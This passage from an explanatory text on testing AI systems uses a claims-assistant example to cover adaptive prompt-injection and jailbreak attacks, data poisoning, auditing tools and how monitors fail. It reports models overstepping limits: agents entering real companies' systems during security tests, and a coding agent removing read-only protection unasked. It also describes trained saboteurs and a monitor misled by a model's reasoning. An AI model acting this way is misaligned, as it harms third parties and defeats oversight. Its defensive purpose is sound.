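A claimant sees only the insurer's decision, which is the lowest level of access. But if the insurer uses an open-weight model, the claimant can download the same model and practise on it. The National Academies report found that published research often assumed unimpeded access to the model. It considered such access unlikely when a system is well protected, but acknowledged that attackers can develop an attack on a model they can access and then use it on one they can't. The tests should therefore include an attacker who has practised on a copy.

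If testers attack only the whole system, a strong filter can hide a weak model, and the weakness will reappear if someone reconfigures the filter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model without its production safeguards. In an earlier collaboration with British government testers, OpenAI switched off selected safeguards so the testers could probe the others, and supplied model versions with some guardrails removed.

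The tester has to attack the complete system as well as its parts, because multiplying the parts' failure rates can underestimate how often attacks succeed. Suppose the assistant obeys 8% of hidden instructions and a filter misses 10% of them. If the two were independent, 0.8% of attacks would succeed. But an attacker can search for instructions that both pass the filter and work on the assistant. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks could get past several guardrails combined.

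### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the forbidden result within the stated budget. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is pass@k from the attacker's side. With p = 1%, a single attempt almost always fails, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% over 100 attempts and more than 99% over 500.

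Real attempts are not independent. An attack that the model detects on one claim will probably fail again on the same claim, so repeating it helps less than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure succeeds more often than the formula predicts. Some attackers never get 100 attempts, because the insurer will notice a customer who submits a claim every day.

CAISI measured how much repeating an attack raised its chance of hijacking an agent powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks. It used five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time, and at least one of 25 attempts succeeded 80% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so some combinations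 of task and attack must have been much harder than others. The average also doesn't reflect how much harm each task could do. Stealing the files had a low success rate but would do great damage, while running a malicious program had a high success rate and could enable further attacks.

The same model can look very safe or fairly weak depending on how many attempts the attacker gets. In OpenAI's internal tests, hidden-instruction attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 0.21% of single queries on average. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, its estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Fifteen independent attempts at 0.21% would give only about 3%, so the rest of the gap must come from differences between the tests, such as their attacks and scenarios.

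An attacker's success rate can change when they keep trying over a conversation instead of sending a single message. In Cisco's tests, the rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5. It fell against three Amazon models, so a tester can't infer one rate from the other. The rate for conversations with Grok 4.1 Fast was almost 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on.

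### When attackers adapt to the defence

A fixed set of old attacks mainly measures whether the developer has dealt with those attacks. CAISI's agent resisted the attacks supplied with AgentDojo, a public test of hijacking, better than the previous version had. CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute then organised a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission or on behalf of a tester. The team developed new attacks on a random subset of office tasks and tried them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest old one. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments, which the team had not designed them for.

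Nasr and colleagues did the same for 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks all repeated a cycle of proposing candidates, scoring the results, and using the promising candidates to propose better ones. In one version, a language model suggested changes to earlier attempts. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model to produce more successful attempts.

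The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences. For two that restated the user's task or marked which text to trust, the rate rose from as little as 1% under fixed attacks to over 95%. For a model trained to resist hidden instructions, it rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters tested let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

Attacks on MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice, succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. The second run replaces the user's request with a harmless dummy task. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, a document probably caused them, and MELON raises an alarm. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time with no information about this design and 95% of the time with full information.

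These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues didn't test them all in the same way. Their attackers also had large amounts of computing time and, when attacking filters, could see the filter's confidence score, which a claimant would not see. The experiments therefore show that these defences are not robust, but they don't estimate how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

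### People and automated searches

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them. The search therefore missed weaknesses that people could find. This doesn't show that the average person is better than the search, because the comparison is between hundreds of people and one program.

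Automated attacks can also succeed where human testers mostly fail. UK AISI, the British institute, describes an automated attack that worked against an Anthropic defence using only information about whether the defence had blocked an input. Over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming had produced only one fully successful attack on that defence. Testers who can afford both methods should use both.

How well an attack works on other models depends partly on which model it was developed against. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a larger competition, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, while attacks that worked on the weaker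 models were less likely to work on the more robust ones. If the insurer borrows attacks developed on a weaker model, a low success rate will be weak evidence that its own model is secure.

Automated attacks need an automated grader to recognise success, which adds another source of error. An attack can fool the grader instead of the system, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. A grader can also make ordinary mistakes, as the automated judge did in the study of 150 retrained models. The insurer can avoid most of these problems by reading the payment log. The test scenarios can be faulty too, and CAISI had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios before using them.

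### Poisoned training data

A poisoned model, like the digit classifier with the white-square backdoor, may pass every test of its normal behaviour because it misbehaves only when the trigger is present.

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, so poisoning a larger model would take more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by pretraining models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving the larger models proportionally more data. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models, using three seeds for each of 24 combinations of settings.

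The researchers measured the effect by how much perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose when they added the trigger to a prompt. A rise of 50 already meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

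Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights. The results still give the insurer a reason to judge the risk by the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage. If the insurer fine-tunes its assistant on a million old claims, a few hundred from one fraud ring would be a tiny share of the data but may be enough to create a backdoor.

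Without some clue to the trigger, testers have almost no chance of finding it by searching, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible triggers of just three tokens. The National Academies report calls testing every trigger intractable, and recommends simulating a backdoor to see whether the system's monitor detects the misbehaviour. The insurer can do this by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the assistant. It can also test its data checks by adding marked examples to a copy of the training file and counting how many the checks remove, but neither test shows that the real assistant has no backdoor.

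### The effort needed to break leading models

When every system eventually fails, the effort an attack takes is more informative than whether it succeeds. Several public tests measure the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on most forbidden requests of a given kind.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI reports vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but the expert effort needed to break them differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours in *State of Jailbreaks*. He adds that biological misuse took about 5 hours to elicit, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, presumably because developers guard against biological misuse more heavily. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance, and Davies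 attributes the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards. In May 2026, The Star reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that his team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures the effort of an attack in dollars. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding one that worked in every domain cost $58 for Grok 4.5. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in any domain and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

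This test deliberately used weak attackers. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI combined mostly public techniques into about 1,500 attacks and did not adapt them after each refusal. Experts did much better against the GPT-5.6 system. Penligent, a security company, cites OpenAI's system card as saying that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the reported attacks before release, so the two tests did not cover identical systems, but UK AISI expected further work to uncover similar attacks. The $14,000 figure is therefore a lower bound for one method of attack, and a skilled attacker might pay less.

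The most recent figures are lower still but measure single attempts. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of breaking a model's safeguards against chemical misuse in one attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 against Astra would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure could be well above or below that.

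### Whether a higher cost is worth having

Critics argue that a low attack success rate may reflect the attacker's skill more than the defence's strength. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence shouldn't count as secure if an attacker can break it with a day of computing on ordinary hardware. In their view, testers can never prove that a defence works, and can only fail to break it after trying as hard as possible.

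Defenders reply that few attackers have unlimited time, and that making attacks harder stops some of them. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend filters as a useful but limited way to block unsophisticated attacks. Whether the added difficulty helps depends on what the attacker can gain. Suppose it costs £5,000 to find an attack on the claims assistant, and each use brings in £1,000. A criminal who can use it once loses £4,000, but one who can use it 20 times makes £15,000. If the insurer's staff notice the pattern after three payments, the criminal loses £2,000, even though the attack worked every time. Making attacks more expensive to find therefore helps protect the insurer if it also limits how often each attack can be reused.

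The argument is weaker when one success could do enormous harm or when the attacker can go elsewhere. FAR.AI points out that someone seeking help with a weapon can try several models, so a strong safeguard on one only partly protects the public if another costs $58 to break. The insurer has an easier task because it only has to protect its own payments.

### Repair and retesting

After finding a successful attack, the insurer can retrain the model, add a filter or restrict what the model can do. Training on known attacks often fails to stop new ones. Nasr and colleagues found this for three such defences, and note that in image models only training that keeps generating new attacks gave meaningful robustness. OpenAI trains its recent models against an automated attacker and reports large gains. To check whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar attacks, it took half the prompts in its fixed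 jailbreak tests from an attacker that had not supplied training data.

Where possible, a restriction in ordinary code is more dependable. The payment tool can look up the expiry date itself and block payment on an expired policy, whatever the model outputs. A tester can examine the code that does this. Such code can't cover judgments for which the insurer has no rule, such as whether damage was gradual.

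The retest needs to repeat the old attacks, to confirm the repair, and include a new search by attackers who know about the repair. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes doing both for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can favour the newer model. According to the system card, the prompts in its fixed jailbreak set came from attackers instructed to break earlier models, so low scores for those models are unsurprising.

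The final version of a system needs its own test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying that the final version worked. Replaying old attacks is not enough to test a repair, especially if the repair involved retraining, because the best attack on one model is often not the best on its successor.

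### What a test report must state

"The attack success rate was 2%" means almost nothing without the conditions. The insurer's report might contain the following, with invented figures.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| System tested | Assistant version 12, standard settings, with the filter and payment checks on |
| Forbidden result | A payment for damage that the policy excludes, confirmed in the payment log and by a claims handler |
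| Access and knowledge | Sees decisions only, but knows how the filter works and has practised on a copy of the model |
| Attackers and effort | Two specialists for five days each, and an automated search costing £2,000 |
| Adaptation | Attackers saw every result and changed their attacks, then used the finished attacks on 100 new claims |
| Success rate | 2 of 100 claims on the first attempt, 9 of 100 within 20 attempts |
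| Model without the filter and checks | 31 of 100 claims within 20 attempts |
| Effect on honest customers | 4% of honest claims go to a person because of the filter |

The last row matters because an assistant that referred every claim to a person would have an attack success rate of zero. If the insurer tests for several forbidden results, it should report a rate for each, as CAISI's five tasks illustrate.

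With 9 successes in 100 claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 16%. This interval covers only the uncertainty from which claims the tester happened to sample. A better attacker might have found a method that works on all 100. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 20 attempts per claim would have broken about 33 claims instead of 9, so the weakness is concentrated in a few kinds of claim that the insurer can look for.

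## Finding and listing the ways a system fails

Penetration testers look for failures an attacker can cause, but the claims assistant also fails when nobody is attacking it, for instance by reading a dollar invoice as pounds. To list its failure modes, a tester can start from the design and ask what could go wrong at each step, which can reveal a danger before it causes a failure. The tester can also collect actual failures and group them by cause, which turns up failures that nobody would have predicted.

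### Starting from the design

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail, what could cause the failure, what would happen next and how anyone would notice. They usually give each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10, for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a *risk priority number*, and the team works on the failure modes with the highest numbers first. The scores below are invented.

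| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a vague letter to the customer | 2 | 8 | 7 | 112 |
| Reads dollars as pounds | 4 | 6 | 4 | 96 |
| Obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |

This ranking puts vague letters ahead of fraud. Critics object that the scores are only ranks, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. If a severity of 2 stands for a £20 complaint and a 9 for a £100,000 fraud, the harm differs by a factor of 5,000 but the scores differ by a factor of 4.5. Small disagreements about scores can also reorder the list. Raising the detection score for hidden instructions from 5 to 7 gives a product of 126 and moves that failure from last place to first. The car industry's 2019 FMEA handbook replaced the product with a lookup table that gives priority to severity. More simply, the insurer could deal with every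 failure mode above a chosen severity, whatever its other scores.

A language model has no parts with known ways of failing, so the analysts have to list its functions instead, such as reading the amount and deciding whether the policy covers the damage. For each function, they can ask what happens if the answer is wrong, missing, late or about a different claim. Safety analysis depends on complete knowledge of the system, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), but a learned component is specified by its data, which can't cover every input. An FMEA of the assistant will therefore be more useful for describing the consequences of wrong answers than for predicting which claims will get them.

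FMEA also tends to miss accidents in which no part fails. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a four-step method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control.

1. *Name the losses to prevent*, and the conditions that lead to them. One loss is paying for damage that no policy covers.
2. *Draw the control structure*, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The assistant commands the payment system and gets information from the policy database, and staff can overrule the assistant.
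3. *Examine each command.* Could giving it do harm, or not giving it? Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order? Could it stop too soon or go on too long?
4. *Explain how each unsafe command could come about*, even if every part works as designed.

Suppose a customer cancels a policy at noon, but the database doesn't update until overnight. If a pipe bursts that afternoon and the customer files a claim, the assistant will pay it because the database still lists the policy as active. The database, assistant and payment system have all met their specifications, so someone checking one part at a time could easily overlook the problem, whereas analysts using STPA ask when the command "pay" would be unsafe. Both methods still depend on what the analysts can imagine.

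### Varying the conditions of a test

Combinatorial testing is a systematic way to look for failures that depend on several conditions at once. The tester lists the conditions that might matter, such as the currency, the type of damage and the invoice format, and chooses a few values for each. Ten conditions with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, far too many to write and check. But if a failure depends on only two conditions, such as a dollar amount on a scanned invoice, trying every pair of values is enough.

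Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 pairs of values to cover. Each test claim covers 45 of them, one for each pair of conditions, so the tester needs at least 16 claims. Standard software can find a set of about 30 that covers all 720. Thirty claims with randomly chosen values would miss about 104 of the pairs.

The tester writes these claims from a template and so knows the correct answers in advance. Each claim needs several runs, because an error that occurs in 30% of runs has a 17% chance of not appearing in any of five. When a claim fails, the tester changes one condition at a time and reruns it to see which changes prevent the failure.

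Testing every pair of values can miss failures that need three conditions. For example, the assistant might misread the amount only when the invoice is in dollars, the invoice is a scan and the customer's account is very long. There are 7,680 triples of values and each claim covers 120, so 30 claims cover at most 3,600, or 47%. Covering every triple takes at least 64 claims and usually well over 100.

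The main argument for testing conditions only in pairs is that most known failures in ordinary software depend on just one or two conditions. This argument is weaker for a language model, where every word can affect how the model processes the others. No set of combinations will reveal a failure that depends on a condition the tester didn't list.

### Searching for weak subgroups

Claims the insurer has already decided can reveal failures that claims invented by the tester don't. Machine learning systems tend to do better on common cases than on rare ones, and they can rely on coincidental patterns. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs, which used snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

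To find the kinds of claim the assistant gets wrong more often than average, the tester labels each decided claim with its conditions and compares error rates across conditions. Suppose the assistant is right on 90% of 500 claims overall but wrong on 6 of the 20 flood claims with scanned invoices. If these 20 claims were no harder than the rest, the chance of six or more errors would be only 1.1%.

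But the tester has compared 720 pairs of values. If each pair had 20 claims and none was harder than the others, about eight pairs would still look at least this bad by chance. The tester should therefore check a weak subgroup on new claims before treating the weakness as real. Among 50 new flood claims with scanned invoices, the tester should expect about 15 errors if the weakness is real and about 5 if it isn't.

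This search only covers conditions that somebody has labelled. A program can also cluster claims with similar texts and pick out the clusters with many errors. A person then has to work out what the claims in each cluster have in common, and check that explanation on new claims too.

### Using one model to probe another

Automated auditing tools can explore more situations than people have time to write. Petri, an open-source tool from October 2025, uses three models. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation. The *auditor* model plays the user and makes up the replies from any tools the target uses, the *target* is the model under test, and the *judge* scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception. For example, an insurer's seed instruction might tell the auditor to play a customer who insists that a manager has already approved the claim. Anthropic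 first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions and had people read the worst transcripts.

Petri is for discovering unexpected behaviour, while Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a known behaviour occurs. The tester describes the behaviour, and a model generates many scenarios that might bring it out. The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of transcripts that the judge scores at 7 or more out of 10.

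Petri 3.0 came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Testers can now change the auditor and target separately. Anthropic explains that an add-on called Dish also lets them run the target with the system prompt and harness it has in real use. Bloom, which now runs on top of Petri, turns the tester's description into seed instructions and a scoring guide for Petri's auditor and judge (Meridian Labs, *Petri Bloom*).

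#### How well the tools detect problems

One way to check such a tool is to plant a fault and see whether the tool finds it. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to behave in ten odd ways, and Bloom could tell the instructed models from the same models without the instructions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as much. The result depends on the auditor. When the planted behaviour was growing steadily more peppy during a conversation, the altered and ordinary models differed by about six points on the ten-point scale with Claude Opus 4.1 as auditor, but by one point with GPT-5.

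Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two harmless ones. An internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who did not know which models were saboteurs, then had two hours to classify the five models and got them all right. Petri's summaries and average scores alone were enough to identify only one saboteur.

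The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts and didn't show in the averages. If 5 transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 instead of 1, the average rises by only 0.02. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and a tester should do the same. The saboteurs hadn't learned to hide their behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether the audit would catch a model that had.

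The harmless models raised some false alarms. One gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and Bowman put the probability that each was a saboteur above zero but below 50%. False alarms are a bigger problem when real failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain a real failure, and the judge flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. It will flag 9 real failures and about 50 harmless transcripts, so about 85% of its flags will be wrong.

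#### Whether the judge agrees with people

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated best with the human scores, at 0.86, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's correlated at 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, so a different judge may do worse.

A good result for one tool also doesn't validate a different judge on a different task. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) used several judges, each for a particular behaviour. A person checked ten of one judge's verdicts and agreed with seven. With so few checks, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The insurer should have its own staff score a sample of transcripts, including some that the judge passed, because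 checking only the flagged ones can't reveal what the judge missed.

According to Meridian Labs' release notes for Petri 3.0.6, a transcript now stays in the results without a score if the judge refuses to score it. The tester should read these too, since they may include the most harmful transcripts.

#### Making the tests realistic

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote the seed instructions and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. On Claude models, these changes produced a median reduction of 47.3% in how often the target mentioned being tested. But the more realistic scenarios also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious. Some models missed them, so a lower misbehaviour score may reflect a missed opportunity.

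To make audits realistic, Lim and Neo cut a real coding session partway through, let the auditor continue it, and score only what the target does after the cut. They had a judge compare each transcript with real ones and pick the more realistic. The judge picked their continued sessions 42% of the time and the original real sessions 43% of the time, but picked audits that Petri had made up from scratch only 29% of the time.

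Making a test more realistic doesn't always change the result. When Anthropic gave the auditor real prompts, tools and code, it won 32.8% of realism comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the target's rate of cheating on its task didn't change significantly.

Elicitation rates don't estimate how often a failure will occur in use. In Lim and Neo's three scenarios, the rate of the unwanted behaviour ranged from 1% to 94% and depended much more on the scenario than on the model. The insurer can use such rates to compare two versions of its assistant on the same scenarios, but not to predict next month's complaints.

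### Grouping failures by cause

Searching for failures can produce hundreds of them, many with the same cause. To turn them into a list of failure modes, people read a sample, write down the trigger, behaviour and consequence of each failure, and group those that seem to share a cause. At least two people then independently assign further failures to the modes on the list. If they often disagree, the modes are defined too vaguely.

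Raw agreement can be misleading here, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) illustrates how kappa differs from the raw rate of agreement, using a program that detects whether an agent verified its work. Human review found no verification in 75 of 81 logs, so a program that always answered "no" would agree with the human labels 93% of the time but have a kappa of 0. The paper's program had a kappa of 0.29. Even that may overstate the agreement, because the human reviewer could see the program's labels and often confirmed them all in one step.

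Cemri and colleagues built MAST, a taxonomy of failures published in 2025, from the logs of systems in which several agents work together. It has 14 failure modes in three groups, covering flaws in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes and poor checking of results. The modes include needlessly repeating steps and losing the conversation history. Three people who independently labelled 15 logs agreed with a kappa of 0.88. Models may apply such labels less consistently. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two models labelled failures in six kinds of task, and their kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.64.

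Microsoft's AI red team based its 2025 taxonomy for agents largely on its own attacks. The taxonomy separates safety failures from security failures, and failures new to agents from older ones that agents make more serious. In its case study, the team planted a false instruction in the memory of an email assistant. The assistant followed the instruction in about 40% of attempts. That rose to more than 80% after the team made an apparently harmless change to the prompt that encouraged the assistant to check its memory before replying.

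A published taxonomy is a useful checklist, but it won't be complete for a different kind of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some of the failure modes it found aren't in MAST, and three of MAST's modes can't occur in these systems because they depend on the agents sharing one process. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) therefore builds a new taxonomy from each system's own logs, and accepts it only if independent annotators apply it consistently to logs that weren't used to build it.

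Failures that look alike may have different causes, which an experiment can separate. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, a coding agent needs to edit a read-only file and can remove the protection without asking. Three models did this. When the researchers added an explicit rule against it, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 sometimes continued. A clearer instruction fixes the failure in the first two models, but Kimi K3 needs further training or a block it can't remove.

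### The 2026 test-environment incidents as an FMEA entry

In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The tests, all built by an outside partner, were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. There were seven runs with four models, and each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The table draws on *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September.

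| Part of the entry | The 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Attack only the simulated targets in the exercise |
| Failure mode | The model enters real systems and continues despite evidence that they are real or outside the exercise |
| Trigger | The prompt rules out internet access, but a misconfiguration provides it |
| Causes | The misconfiguration, prompts that set no limits on targets, biased reading of evidence, and recklessness in pursuit of the task |
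| Effects | Access to private data and credentials, changed or deleted records, and a malicious package that 15 outside machines installed |
| Missed detection | No similar case in pre-release audits, an incomplete first search of the logs, and a monitor that accepted the model's reasoning |
| Remedies | Isolated test environments, monitors that stop a run, rules for partners, new audit scenarios and further training |

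#### Testing the causes

When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. It later withdrew that judgement because it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. To test the causes, the researchers edited the transcripts and let the models continue from chosen points.

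Claude Opus 4.7's main error was about permission. It recognized that it was dealing with a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. It acted against the company in 69% of unedited replays and 67% of replays with added evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading. A direct note from the operator lowered it to zero.

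Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that everything was a simulation. Adding evidence to the contrary made it more likely to write that the system might be real, but did not significantly change its actions. It abandoned its original plan only when told outright that it was on the real internet. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. An instruction at the start of a many-hour run is therefore a weak safeguard.

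Anthropic found no single root cause in training. Before releasing Mythos 5, it removed some training tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when the task is impossible, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now thinks removing them was a mistake that probably contributed to the problem.

#### Why the checks missed them

The pre-release audits had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. The first search afterwards covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident when it scanned that set in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a filter to select 9.2 million for a model to review. That review found the same four incidents and no others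 as serious.

The researchers also tested whether an existing monitor, which reads transcripts after a run, would have caught the incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. A tester who relies on a model to review an agent's logs should run the review both with and without the agent's explanations.

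#### The remedies and the remaining risk

Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. It has added monitors that halt a run when a model probes the edge of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). But the remedies also have to deal with the models' behaviour, because another environment may be misconfigured.

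To measure that behaviour, the researchers simulated the situation with an internal version of Petri. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models are better but far from safe by this measure. The auditor was trying to provoke harmful actions, so the rates are probably too high. The models also took these actions only when they believed the situation was in some way fake, which was true in the simulation.

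The incidents show why multiplying FMEA scores is risky. Seven runs among 481 million transcripts would get the lowest occurrence score, 1. With severity and detection both at 9, the product is 81, lower than the 112 for the insurer's vague letters. Yet the failure was rare mainly because its trigger was rare. An FMEA entry should therefore state how often the trigger occurs and how often the failure follows when it does.

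### Estimating what is still missing

However long the list of failure modes, the tester will want to know how much it leaves out. Suppose the insurer takes a random sample of 2,000 decided claims, on which the assistant makes 200 errors, and groups the errors into modes. If 12 of the modes have occurred only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

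number of modes seen exactly once ÷ number of failures = 12 ÷ 200 = 6%

This works because a failure removed at random from the 200 can be treated as the next one to arrive. Its mode would be new to the tester only if no other failure shared it, which is true of 12 of the 200.

The estimate is rough. If another 8 modes have occurred exactly twice, its approximate 95% interval runs from 1% to 11%. With the assistant wrong on 10% of claims, a 6% chance means about 6 claims in every 1,000 will fail in a way that isn't on the list.

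The estimate doesn't measure how many modes are missing or how bad they are. The missing 6% could be a single mode or a hundred very rare ones, and one of them might be far worse than anything on the list. The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides the failures. Splitting "wrong currency" into dollars, euros and yen may create more modes that have occurred only once, which would raise the estimate.

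The calculation is valid only if the next failures come from the same version of the assistant and the same mix of claims, and the tester finds and labels them in the same way. Failures from combinatorial tests or Petri don't belong in the count, because the tester chose those situations deliberately. If the insurer changes the model or starts covering boats, it needs to begin a new count. Anthropic's audits before the incidents had sampled no exercises with an accidental internet connection, so nobody could have estimated the chance of this failure by counting the ones those audits had found.

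## How much a record of passed tests proves

Testers estimate undiscovered failure modes from the errors they have seen, but sometimes they have seen none. Suppose an improved version of the claims assistant decides all 3,000 test claims correctly. The insurer wants to know how often it could still be wrong on the next million claims.

### The limit after zero failures

If the assistant is wrong on a share p of claims and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

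(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 3,000 passes with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 1 in 20 runs of 3,000 tests would have no failures. A rate of 0.1% is still compatible with the result, and would mean 1,000 wrong decisions in a million claims. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 passes aren't enough to show that.

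One failure in the 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, or 0.16%. The tester can't fix the fault and then remove the failure from the record, because the repaired assistant is a different system with no test record of its own.

Demanding a perfect run also fails many systems that are good enough. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 3,000 claims without a mistake only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for a larger test that tolerates some failures. If p₀ is the highest acceptable rate and p the rate the tester expects, then

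n ≥ (a√(p(1 − p)) + b√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² ÷ (p₀ − p)²

Here a and b depend on the chances of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one, and both are 1.645 if the tester sets each chance at 5%. With p₀ at 0.1% and p at 0.05%, the test needs about 31,500 claims and allows about 22 failures.

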